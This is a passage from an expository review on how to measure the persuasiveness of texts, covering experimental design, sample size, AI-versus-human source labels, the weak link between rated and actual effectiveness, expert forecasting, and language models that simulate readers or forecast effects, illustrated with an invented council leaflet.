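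This may be because the model and the human advisers gave similar advice. When the model suggested an amount for the charity, it averaged £36.70, compared with £35.90 for the human advisers. If both recommend the same thing, being more convincing makes little difference to the outcome. The results also don't show that models can't affect donations. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that models asking for money on behalf of a charity were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers.

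The same outcome can be summarized with different figures. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that their strongest warning reduced the average change in belief by 28 per cent. It also reduced the share of people who began in strong agreement with the misconception and ended up rejecting it, from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent, a reduction of 36 per cent. Absolute and relative changes can differ too. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), a fall of 10 points in confidence was also a fall of 11.8 per cent, because people started well below 100.

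### Pleasing the researcher, dropping out and forgetting

Residents who read a leaflet in favour of the closure and then rate the closure again can guess what answer the council hopes for, and some will give it out of politeness. The control group, which reads nothing, gets no such hint, so the difference in mean ratings between the groups includes the effect of politeness as well as persuasion.

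A cover story helps keep participants from answering to please the researcher. Gallegos and colleagues told participants that they were taking part in a public opinion survey and revealed the real purpose at the end. Comparing two leaflets for the same cause also helps, because both give readers the same hint about what the researcher wants, but it doesn't measure the effect of reading a leaflet compared with reading none. When real money is at stake, participants can lose some by answering to please the researcher, which is a good reason to take Maier and colleagues' result seriously.

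Drop-out can create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose 100 residents would give an average rating of 60, but the ten most hostile, who would average 15, quit halfway through the leaflet. The remaining 90 average 65, so the leaflet appears to have raised ratings by five points. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because people drop out after they are assigned.

Boissin and colleagues told some participants that the chatbot arguing with them was an AI and others that it was an "expert". In the expert group, 47.5 per cent left before the end, compared with 42.7 per cent in the AI group, a gap too large to put down to chance. The researchers then repeated the analysis as if nobody who left had changed their mind, and still found no difference between the groups. This is a strict test of whether the conversations persuade people, but a weaker test of whether the two labels work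 equally well, because the assumption makes the groups look more alike.

Excluding participants can cause the same problem. Ballot and colleagues told one group that the chatbot was a person, then removed 87 people who doubted it. They acknowledge that this may have left the most gullible participants in the study. The excluded participants were similar to those who remained in initial belief, age and education, but it is hard to tell from these measures whether they were equally gullible.

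Some effects also fade. In the Norbridge table, after a month, readers of the council's leaflet are still 6 points above where they started. The control group has drifted up by 2, so the remaining effect is 4 points, or 40 per cent of the original. The lead over the rival leaflet has shrunk to 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size. Follow-up surveys also lose more participants, so drop-out becomes a bigger problem as the effect shrinks.

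How much of a change in belief lasts varies a good deal. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced 2,190 people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, an effect they described as durable. In the contest between AI and expert persuaders, the effects shrank substantially within months. A researcher who measures belief only once, straight after reading, can't tell whether a text's effect will last.

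### How many readers it takes

Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, using the conventional 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. For this, the true difference (δ) has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold, and another 0.84 so that four experiments in five get past it. Setting δ equal to 2.8 × σ × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

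n per group ≈ 16σ²/δ²

If the standard deviation is 25 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two texts takes 16 × 625 ÷ 25, or 400 readers per text. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 10,000 per text. Halving the difference quadruples the number of readers needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

Gallegos and colleagues planned for 500 people per label to detect a difference of 3 points. With a standard deviation of 25, they would have needed about 1,100 per label. Their plan makes sense because they adjusted for people's earlier opinions, and 500 is enough if the remaining standard deviation is about 17.

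The same arithmetic also helps interpret a null result. Maier and colleagues had roughly 140 decision-makers per group, enough to detect a difference of about £8 between two groups' average donations but not one of £3. The interval for the effect of the model's advice on donations, compared with no advice, runs from about £10 less to £1 more. They describe the evidence for no effect as weak to moderate, which is more accurate than the second half of their title, "neither changes incentivised behaviour".

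Testing many texts at once creates another problem. Suppose the council asks a model for a large number of drafts, tests them all, and picks the one with the highest score. A draft can come top because it is good or because it happened to get sympathetic readers, and the second is more likely when the drafts are similar. If true effects and errors both follow a bell curve, the expected size of a draft's true lead over the average is

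expected true lead = measured lead × variance of true effects ÷ (variance of true effects + standard error²)

Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and each estimate has a standard error of 2. A draft that scores 5 points above the average then has an expected true lead of 5 × 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 1 point. The other 4 points are luck. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage.

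These numbers are realistic. About 156 readers per draft would give a standard error of 2 points, without adjusting for earlier opinions. Among twenty such drafts, the winner would typically score about 4 points above the average but actually be less than 1 point better. With 2,500 readers per draft, the standard error would fall to 0.5, and four-fifths of a measured lead would be real. Testing the winner again requires fewer readers, as long as they are new readers whose answers weren't used to select it.

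### The same words from a different author

Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text may also affect how they respond to it. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* distinguishes three ways of studying this. Researchers can compare texts by people and by AI without naming the source, compare them with the true source named, or keep the text the same and change only the stated source. Only the third method isolates the effect of the stated source.

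Asking people afterwards who they thought the author was doesn't show how that belief affected them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, participants who believed they had debated an AI had 37 per cent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate than those who believed they had debated a person. People may listen more readily to an AI, or those who lost the argument may have preferred to think they had lost to a machine. The paper warns against reading the result as cause and effect.

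Gallegos and colleagues gave participants the same message about a policy, with an introduction attributing it to an "expert AI model", to a human policy expert, or to nobody. Of those who saw a label, 92 per cent believed it. Support rose by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one (the interval for the difference ran from −2.89 to 0.80). Compared with no label, the difference was 0.11 points (−1.73 to 1.96). A label might therefore still change support by a point or two, but it clearly didn't cancel an average change of nearly 10 points. Among older participants, however, support rose by about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

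Some other research seems to contradict this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. Both results could be right, since judging an argument is different from changing one's mind. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which warning labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The labels probably had this effect because a picture is evidence only if a camera took it, whereas the quality of an argument for importing cheaper medicines doesn't depend on who wrote it.

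There is also evidence that an AI label can make readers more open to opposing views. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025) describes experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek, who gave people a message against their position on an issue such as vaccination. Readers who thought AI had written it were more receptive, more willing to share it, and less hostile to the other side. However, these are measures of openness, which can increase without a change in belief.

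Labels could matter more in conversation, because readers can answer back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino ran with Jung, in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others thought they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to argue for the opposite view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

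Tomaino and Jung suggest that people see an AI's position as fixed, so they find little point in trying to change it. When people argue, they come up with reasons for their own view, which strengthens it. To test this explanation, the researchers told some participants that the AI could be persuaded and gave others the goal of persuading it. Both groups argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank. The AI also lost its advantage when participants got a message they couldn't answer, which fits what Gallegos and colleagues found with written messages. Tomaino gives no effect sizes in this account, so it is hard to say how much the mechanism matters in practice.

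Other conversation experiments had different results. Boissin and colleagues found no significant difference between the "AI" and "expert" labels among 955 people. They also found no difference in how often participants used words that connect an argument, such as "but", whereas Tomaino and Jung had found fewer of these words in conversations with a supposed AI. Ballot and colleagues found the opposite effect. Belief in Covid-19 conspiracy theories fell by 5.9 points more when participants thought they were talking to a person, which made the human label nearly twice as effective.

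The exclusions could account for some of that gap. With the 87 people who saw through the deception included, the gap would have been about 4 points if they had changed their minds as much as the AI-label group did, and under 2 points if they had not changed their minds at all. The AI-label group also got replies that a second model had rewritten to sound human, and these were blunter than people expect from a chatbot. Still, the result seriously challenges any general claim that people are more open to AI.

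The studies may disagree partly because the supposed human was a different kind of person in each. Gallegos and colleagues used a policy expert, Boissin and colleagues an unspecified "expert", Tomaino and Jung a fellow participant, and Ballot and colleagues a journalist, a communication student and a trainee social worker. People may argue with a stranger about exercise but defer to an expert on drug imports. If so, comparing "human" with "AI" has no single answer, because the result depends on who the human is supposed to be.

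What people believe about a particular AI can matter more than knowing that it is an AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison told some of their 2,144 participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest version of this warning, which added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party, reduced the change in belief by 28 per cent (interval 16 to 40 per cent). People who saw this version also wrote more and argued more, which is consistent with Tomaino and Jung's explanation. But DiGiuseppe and Robison randomised only the warning, so people may have argued more because they were less convinced.

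The definition of a reader effect therefore needs another term. If B(i, t, s) is what reader i believes after reading text t and taking it to come from source s, the effect of the text is

B(i, t, s) − B(i, c)

where c is the control condition, as before. Changing s may change the result even if every word of t stays the same, so persuasiveness can't be a property of the text alone. How much this matters for forecasting depends on the setting. For a one-off message about an obscure policy, ignoring the source would have caused an error of a point or two at most. For a conversation about Covid-19, it might have caused an error of nearly half.

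In a conversation, the text t is not fixed in advance, because the model responds to what the reader writes. When Maier and colleagues asked their model directly how to divide the £97, it gave the entire amount to charity all 20 times. In conversation with people who mostly wanted to keep some of the money, the same model suggested giving £36.70 on average. Its answers in isolation poorly predicted what it would write in conversation, let alone what people would do.

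### Seven studies and one average

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared the persuasiveness of language models and people. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. The pooled value was 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Models and people were therefore about equally persuasive on average, though this doesn't show how persuasive either was.

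The seven studies supplied twelve estimates, which measure quite different things:

| Outcome | How people answered | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 5-point scale | 4 |
| Support for a policy | 5-point or 101-point scale | 3 |
| Agreement with a propaganda claim | 5-point scale | 1 |
| How persuasive the message seemed | 5-point scale | 2 |
| Intention to act | 5-point scale | 1 |
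| Following the persuader's advice in a quiz | Yes or no | 1 |

Hedges' g puts all of these outcomes on a common scale, but a rating of a vaccine message still doesn't measure whether readers changed their minds about vaccines. When a study reported more than one outcome, Hölbling and colleagues chose the one closest to real belief or behaviour. Even so, two of the twelve estimates are ratings of how persuasive a message seemed, and only one involves behaviour.

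The average of 0.02 also hides a lot of variation. I², which estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance, was 76 per cent. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true value in a new study of the same kind could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.2, where people are clearly more persuasive, to 0.25, where the model is. That range is more useful than the average to someone choosing between a chatbot and a human writer.

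Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the choice of model, the topic and the format (a single message or a conversation) explained the variation between studies. None of the three made a significant difference on its own. An equation combining them explained 82 per cent of the variation and estimated that conversations were more persuasive than single messages by about half a standard deviation. But the equation estimates six numbers from twelve results, and it also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4. Hölbling and colleagues caution that it may be fitting noise. The format comparison is even less reliable, because the paper counts seven single-message results in one place and eight in another, and reclassifying one result out of twelve could easily change the answer.

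The pooled average is also out of date. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model in the data is Claude Sonnet 3.7. Current models have since beaten expert human persuaders in conversation, so the finding that models and humans are equally persuasive describes an earlier generation of models. The average also combines results from seven teams that each measured persuasion differently.

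## Whether people can tell which text will persuade

A council that can't afford thousands of readers per draft can instead ask a few dozen people how persuasive they find each one, which measures perceived effectiveness. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), which studied replies to vaccine-sceptical posts, used a typical questionnaire with eight seven-point scales. Four concern the message's impact (persuasive, effective, convincing, compelling) and four concern qualities that should produce it (reasonable, logical, rational, true to life). The answers on the eight scales agreed closely, with a consistency score of 0.91 out of 1, so the questionnaire is reliable, but this doesn't show that it measures actual persuasion.

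*I understand your perspective* (2026) points out that much of the research on persuasion by language models relies on people's perceptions of persuasion. Those perceptions can differ from actual outcomes. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments that varied a chatbot's emotional language and personality in conversations about charity. These changes affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their decisions to donate.

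### A correlation of 0.41

The best-known evidence for using people's ratings of a message to judge its persuasiveness comes from *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007), a meta-analysis by Dillard, Weber and Vail. Across 40 estimates, the average correlation between people's ratings of a message and their attitudes was 0.41. They concluded that ratings are valuable for developing campaigns, but left open whether the ratings are biased.

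The figure includes a correction for measurement error, which makes two things look less closely related than they are:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of ratings × reliability of attitude measure)

If both reliabilities were 0.85, for example, an observed correlation of 0.35 would become 0.41.

Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, objects that this correlation answers the wrong question. It shows that people who rate a message highly tend to have more favourable attitudes. A campaign needs to know whether the message with the higher average rating has the larger average effect, and the first fact doesn't imply the second. These invented readers of the two Norbridge leaflets illustrate the problem:

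| Reader | Leaflet | Persuasiveness rating (0–10) | Support afterwards (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Council's | 2 | 37 |
| 2 | Council's | 4 | 46 |
| 3 | Council's | 6 | 68 |
| 4 | Council's | 8 | 77 |
| 5 | Rival | 3 | 28 |
| 6 | Rival | 5 | 49 |
| 7 | Rival | 7 | 58 |
| 8 | Rival | 9 | 73 |

Across the eight readers, the correlation between rating and support is 0.92. Yet the rival leaflet has a higher average rating than the council's (6 against 5) and produces lower average support (52 against 57). If each row stood for 100 people in a randomised trial, the difference in support would be too large to attribute to chance, and a council that chose by rating would print the less persuasive leaflet.

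The correlation in the table comes from differences between readers. People who already like car-free streets will tend to admire any leaflet in favour of them, and to support the closure afterwards even if the leaflet had no effect. O'Keefe suggests that ratings may largely measure how inclined readers already were to agree. In one study he cites, people who had received the HPV vaccine rated messages about it more favourably than people who hadn't.

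### Comparing messages with messages

In 2018, O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages for which researchers had both ratings and measured effects. The message with the higher rating was also the more effective one in 58 per cent of them, which was not significantly different from chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' ranks on the two measures was −0.05. (The review itself treated correlations across individuals as relevant evidence, and O'Keefe later used that passage as an example of the mistake.)

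If the 151 comparisons were independent, the 95 per cent interval around the 58 per cent figure would run from about 50 to 66 per cent, so ratings could be no better than chance or could be right about two times in three.

*Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (2007) provides another argument for using ratings. In its five studies, with 119 to 237 participants each, the data fit better with high ratings leading to persuasion than with persuasion leading to high ratings. If high ratings do lead to persuasion, improving a message's rating should make it more effective. But a message can also change beliefs in ways that its readers don't notice or don't credit, so a message with a lower rating could still be more persuasive overall.

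Bigsby, Seitz and Cappella argue that anti-smoking messages can change smokers' intentions beyond what their earlier desire to quit would predict, and that ratings predict attempts to quit. This partly answers the idea that ratings only measure readiness to quit. However, O'Keefe points out that each smoker in their research watched four adverts from a set of 100 before reporting any intentions. That design can't show which advert worked best.

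Messages that people rate as more persuasive may not persuade more when tested. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a study from the Covid-19 pandemic, participants in two pretests rated several short messages as more persuasive than a standard public health message. The researchers used the ratings to choose four messages, which they tested on new participants. All four increased people's intentions to follow health guidelines compared with no message, but across three studies none consistently beat the standard one. A message that appealed to reciprocity looked promising at first but showed no significant advantage when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later. The first result may have been a false positive, or opinions about the pandemic may have hardened in the meantime.

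Measuring attitudes in an experiment is a much better substitute for measuring behaviour than asking people to rate messages. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* describes another meta-analysis by O'Keefe, of 317 studies that compared two messages. The message with the larger effect on attitudes also had the larger effect on behaviour in 49 of 60 comparisons (82 per cent). For intentions, the figure was 102 of 109 (94 per cent). So ratings are weak because they ask people to judge the message, not because people answer questions instead of acting. In an experiment, people answer questions about the topic, and the researcher compares the groups.

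Ratings may still help to find confusing sentences or discard hopeless drafts, but they are poor evidence that one model's text persuades better than another's.

### Asking the professionals

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested 172 messages on 21 issues and found that people who work in politics were no better than the public at predicting which ones would persuade. The messages came from real sources, such as advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). One message in favour of legal marijuana cited a poll in which 66 per cent of Americans supported it. Another, from the same organisation, argued that the government could better spend its resources on things like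 testing rape kits.

To measure the messages' effects, the researchers first randomly assigned 23,167 people to read messages on three issues or to read nothing, then asked for their opinions on those issues, which produced 67,215 observations. Next, 1,524 political practitioners made 22,763 predictions of the effects, and 21,247 laypeople made 63,442. According to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*, 65 per cent of the practitioners had worked in politics for more than ten years, and 91 per cent had helped to develop political messages.

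Practitioners and laypeople both did barely better than chance. Laypeople expected much larger effects than the experiment found, and once Broockman and colleagues adjusted for this, practitioners were not meaningfully more accurate than laypeople. Highly experienced practitioners and people who called themselves experts on an issue did no better. Stafford reports in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, citing an interview with Broockman, that the experts also disagreed with one another, so they did not all share the same mistaken theory.

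In some other studies, experts predicted more accurately than laypeople. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages about wearing masks would compare with a baseline message. The forecasts correlated with the results, and both expert groups were more accurate than laypeople, though all three groups overestimated the effects. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive forecasting interventions* also found that both kinds of expert outperformed the public. Academics were better at spotting interventions that didn't work, and practitioners were better at spotting those that did.

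Part of the experts' advantage in such studies may come from expecting smaller effects, which is a different skill from ranking messages. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compared the predictions of 640 behavioural scientists with those of crude rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and the rules did at least as well. Someone who predicts no effect for every message will usually be close to the truth, but can't tell which message is the most persuasive.

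Marketers' spending is a less direct test of expert judgement. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) treated the budget one large company gave each of more than 1,000 adverts as a sign of its marketers' confidence in that advert. Budgets correlated at only 0.08 with clicks, and at no more than about 0.2 with any measure of performance. But companies set budgets for many reasons, so budgets are weak evidence of what the marketers believed.

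### What 617 campaign adverts had in common

Even if intuition fails, a general theory of persuasive features might still predict what will persuade. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) tests this with unusually good data. Swayable, a company that tests adverts, supplied every relevant experiment it had run for American campaigns in 2018 and 2020, so the campaigns couldn't withhold embarrassing results. The data cover 146 experiments, 617 video adverts and more than 500,000 respondents. All the adverts supported Democrats or opposed Republicans.

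Respondents watched either a campaign advert or a public service announcement on an unrelated subject, such as texting while driving. They then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate, on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The researchers estimated how much the adverts' true effects varied, after removing the variation that chance would produce:

| Elections | Average effect on vote choice (points) | Standard deviation of true effects | 95% interval for the standard deviation |
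|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.90 to 1.99 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.00 to 0.85 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.14 to 0.50 |

On average, the standard deviation was about half the size of the effect, so adverts 50 per cent better or worse than average were common. In the middle row, however, the interval includes zero, so those adverts may all have worked about equally well.

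Research assistants coded each advert's features, including its tone, its main speaker, the emotions it appealed to and the facts it contained. Hewitt and colleagues then tested whether these features predicted the adverts' effects. In 39 sets of comparisons across elections, only pushiness had a consistent and statistically significant relationship. Pushier adverts did more to improve opinions of the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, but this didn't hold for vote choice. Pushiness was also hard to code. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, individual coders scored 0.23 for pushiness, compared with more than 0.8 for features such as the speaker's gender.

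Together, the main features explained between 0 and 32 per cent of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election. Even the 32 per cent would help a campaign only if it knew in advance which features would matter, and features that predicted success in 2018 often failed to do so in 2020. A campaign that applied the lessons of one election could easily have chosen the wrong adverts for the next.

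Some evidence points the other way. *Predictive validity of evidence-based persuasion principles* scored pairs of adverts by how closely they followed a list of principles. The advert with the higher score was the more effective one in 75 per cent of pairs, while experts' judgement was right in 55 per cent. But "effective" meant that people remembered the advert the next day, and people can remember an advert that didn't persuade them.

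Hewitt and colleagues conclude that campaigns should test their adverts in experiments. They simulated a Senate campaign that pays $15,000 to make an advert, $2.50 per test subject, and $200 in advertising for each vote gained. The campaign would do best to spend 10 to 13 per cent of its media budget on experiments if its adverts varied as much as those in the archive, and nothing if they barely differed.

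### How well a perfect judge would do

Several things make these predictions hard, and some of them would affect even a judge who knew the true average effect of every text.

Small differences between adverts would limit how much this judge could achieve. If true effects follow a bell curve, the best of ten adverts is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Choosing it would have added about 0.5 points to the average effect of 0.85 in the 2020 presidential race, and about 2.2 points to the average of 2.27 in 2018. Both gains are large relative to the average effects, but the 2020 gain would be hard to detect without a very large experiment.

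Noise in the experiment would limit the judge's score. A test of forecasts compares them with measured effects, which include chance error. If both the true effects and the errors follow bell curves, the chance that a perfect judge picks the measured winner from two texts is

½ + arctan(τ/s) ÷ π

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects, s is the standard error of each text's measured result, and the angle is in radians. When τ and s are equal, the perfect judge scores 75 per cent.

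The presidential adverts had about 717 viewers each. Suppose the standard deviation of viewers' answers was 20 points after adjusting for their politics. Then s is about 0.75, more than twice τ, and the perfect judge would score only 64 per cent. Ten times as many viewers would raise this to 81 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to O'Keefe's 58 per cent. If the experiments he reviewed identified the better message 70 per cent of the time, and their errors were unrelated to the ratings, the ratings must also have been right about 70 per cent of the time. Ratings may therefore be more accurate than they look, although the average rank correlation of about zero suggests otherwise. Broockman and colleagues had fewer than 400 observations per message, so noise probably lowered their forecasters' apparent accuracy too. That noise would shrink any measured advantage practitioners had over laypeople,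 but wouldn't remove it.

Lack of feedback affects only real judges. A campaign finds out whether it won, but not how many votes each advert gained or lost. Field experiments could measure this, but a 2018 review that Hewitt and colleagues cite found only one published field experiment on candidates' television adverts.

Real judges may also differ from the people they are trying to persuade. Of the practitioners in Broockman and colleagues' study, 72 per cent were Democrats. Stafford suspects that young, highly political campaign staff mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters. This is plausible but can't be the main problem, because laypeople did about as badly and the ratings O'Keefe reviewed usually came from members of the intended audience. More representative judges with better feedback might well do better, but small differences and noisy experiments would still limit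 their forecasts and those of any language model.

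## Predicting effects with language models

People who work in politics did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would persuade. A language model that predicted better would let Norbridge council assess a thousand drafts of the leaflet for much less than it costs to recruit readers. Researchers get such predictions from models in three main ways.

### Judges, simulated readers and trained models

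The simplest way to predict a text's effect is to ask a model to judge the text. The model takes the text, often with a description of the audience, and returns a score for persuasiveness, a yes-or-no answer, or a forecast of the effect, such as "4 points".

A language model can simulate the readers in an experiment. The researcher gives the model a profile, such as a 52-year-old shop owner who drives to work, then either the paragraph or a control text, and asks it to rate the closure from 0 to 100. The researcher can also ask for a rating before giving it the text. After repeating this with many profiles, the researcher calculates the difference in mean ratings between the two texts, as in a real experiment.

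Unlike a person, a simulated reader that has read the paragraph can also answer as if it had never read it. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) had each profile answer in both conditions in separate sessions. This provides both terms of B(i, t) − B(i, c), but they are the model's answers, not a person's.

A simulation can get the ratings wrong and still get the effect right, because an error that is the same in both conditions cancels out. Suppose real residents average 57 after reading the paragraph and 55 after reading the control text, an effect of 2 points. A simulation that gives 70 and 68 overstates both ratings by 13 points but still gives the correct effect. A simulation that gives 57 and 51 is closer to the real ratings, but its effect is 6 points, three times the real one.

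Hou and Wang (2026) explain in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* that repeating a simulation gives a more precise estimate of how the model answers but does not change the gap between the model and people. With 100,000 simulated residents, the second simulation would give a very narrow interval around 6 points, even though the true effect is 2.

The third way is to train a model on the results of past experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues used 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments to train and test Socrates, a model that predicts how people would answer in a new experiment. According to *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), they trained it on 170 of the experiments and held out the other 40. On unseen experiments, its predictions matched the distribution of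 human answers 36 per cent better than the same model's did before finetuning, or 26 per cent better in another version of their paper. Hackenburg and colleagues used a related tool, a reward model, to pick more persuasive replies.

Matching the distribution of answers is easier than predicting an effect, because most of the variation in answers is unrelated to what people read. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) reports that models trained on data from a pilot study could rank participants to some extent, but largely reproduced the pilot's treatment effects. If a small pilot overstated an effect, a model trained on it would probably overstate it too. The paper concludes that the models do not supply the size of the effect, which the trial is run to measure.

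### Seventy survey experiments

Much of the evidence on simulated readers comes from a study in *Nature* by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026). They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, publishing their plans before collecting the data. Ashokkumar and colleagues prompted GPT-4 with descriptions of hypothetical Americans and each experiment's messages and questions, then compared the simulated answers across conditions.

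The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects, and 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data. Shao and colleagues reanalysed the data released with the *Nature* version and found a correlation of 0.81 across the 156 comparisons that the original researchers had made hypotheses about.

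The correlation is at least as high for unpublished studies, which the model had never seen, as for published ones. Memory of published findings therefore can't explain it.

GPT-4's forecasts were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on the study that combining the two was more accurate than using either alone. This suggests that the model and the people made partly different mistakes.

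The study also covered 15 megastudies, with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many interventions at once, such as different messages encouraging vaccination, and measures the same outcome for all of them. The correlations were lower for the megastudies but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

Accurate predictions for a whole population don't guarantee accurate predictions for every group. Bickley reports that GPT-4 did broadly well across demographic groups in the study, with somewhat better accuracy for white and Republican participants. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a separate analysis for the Pew Research Center, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal. That finding is about opinions rather than effects, but a council that wanted a different leaflet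 for each age group should be wary of using simulation to choose the leaflets.

### Ranking and calibration

GPT-4's main fault was overestimating the effects, by a factor of about two according to Bickley. The correlations don't show this.

Forecasts rank texts well if the texts with higher predictions have larger effects. They are well calibrated if the effects are, on average, as large as predicted. Suppose four drafts have true effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. A model that predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8 ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated. A model that predicts 2.5 for every draft is right on average but useless for choosing between them. The council needs accurate ranking to decide which leaflet to print, and good calibration to decide whether printing one is worth the money.

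Shao and colleagues measured GPT-4's calibration by comparing it with the crudest possible forecast, that no text has any effect:

error reduction = 1 − (average squared error of the model ÷ average squared error of always predicting zero)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than always predicting zero scores 0. GPT-4 scored 0.10, which rose to 0.66 when Shao and colleagues rescaled its predictions for each study by a factor estimated from the other studies.

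A little algebra shows why rescaling helped so much. Let r be the correlation and k the typical size of a prediction divided by the typical size of a measured effect. If predictions and effects both average close to zero, then

error reduction = 2rk − k²

With r = 0.81, a score of 0.10 implies that k is about 1.56, so the predictions were typically about one and a half times too large. The score is highest when k equals r, and it is then r², or 0.66, which is what Shao and colleagues found. Lowering k from 1.56 to 0.81 means multiplying every prediction by about 0.52. This is a bigger cut than dividing by 1.56, because part of the variation in the predictions is error and should shrink too.

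GPT-4 did not overestimate every effect. Hou and Wang compared the absolute sizes of its estimates with those from human participants in text-based survey experiments, and GPT-4's were larger only 52.9 per cent of the time. Its overestimates must therefore have been much larger than its underestimates. Chance error in the human results also makes very small effects look larger than they are, which hides some of the overestimation.

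A model's predictions can be useful even if poor calibration makes them score badly. Shao and colleagues counted a prediction as matching the human result if the 90 per cent interval for the difference between the two lay within 0.20 standard deviations of zero. GPT-4's original predictions matched in 58 of the 156 comparisons, while always predicting zero would have matched in 72. But in 16 comparisons GPT-4 matched and zero did not, and a model that ignored the texts would be expected to do this in fewer than two. So GPT-4 did respond to the content of the texts. The comparison also shows that when a human experiment finds a small effect, a "matching" simulation is weak evidence of predictive ability, because a prediction of no effect would often have matched too.

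A correction factor for one model may not suit another. Shao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate two experiments in which people were told how many others support action on climate change, and found no sign that it overestimated the effects. On one index of beliefs about social norms, Claude's answers moved by 0.065 standard deviations and people's by 0.351, so halving Claude's prediction would have made it less accurate.

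Newer models can also forecast the size of effects directly. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economics studies, most of them randomised trials, and asked them for numerical forecasts without web access. To keep the models from remembering the answers, Vivalt used only studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The 39 papers provided 3,068 forecasting targets. The main analysis used the 1,459 targets, from 36 papers, that corresponded closely enough to reported results.

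The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 of these effects, from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations and its mean error 0.098. These were the average squared errors on the same papers:

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.0400 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

Without rescaling, GPT-6 Astra's forecasts had 47 per cent less error than always predicting zero, by Shao and colleagues' measure. Some of the remaining error is chance variation in the studies. For the effects where Vivalt could subtract that variation, the reduction was 62 per cent. When the model forecast an effect one point larger, the reported effect was on average 0.86 points larger, so its forecasts were only slightly too spread out. Vivalt also asked for an 80 per cent interval with each forecast, and about 80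 per cent of results fell inside. The intervals were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

This calibration is much better than GPT-4's, but the studies also differ in method and subject. Vivalt asked for the effect itself instead of simulating participants, and studied economic programmes instead of leaflets. The sample is also small, because the results come from only 21 papers and those from the same paper tend to be right or wrong together. Still, the tendency to predict effects twice as large as they are seems specific to one model and method.

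### Why similar drafts are harder

The council's problem is harder than the one in the *Nature* study, because its thousand drafts all argue for the same street closure. A model can do very well across different topics and still fail at this. Suppose the council has three drafts on each of three topics:

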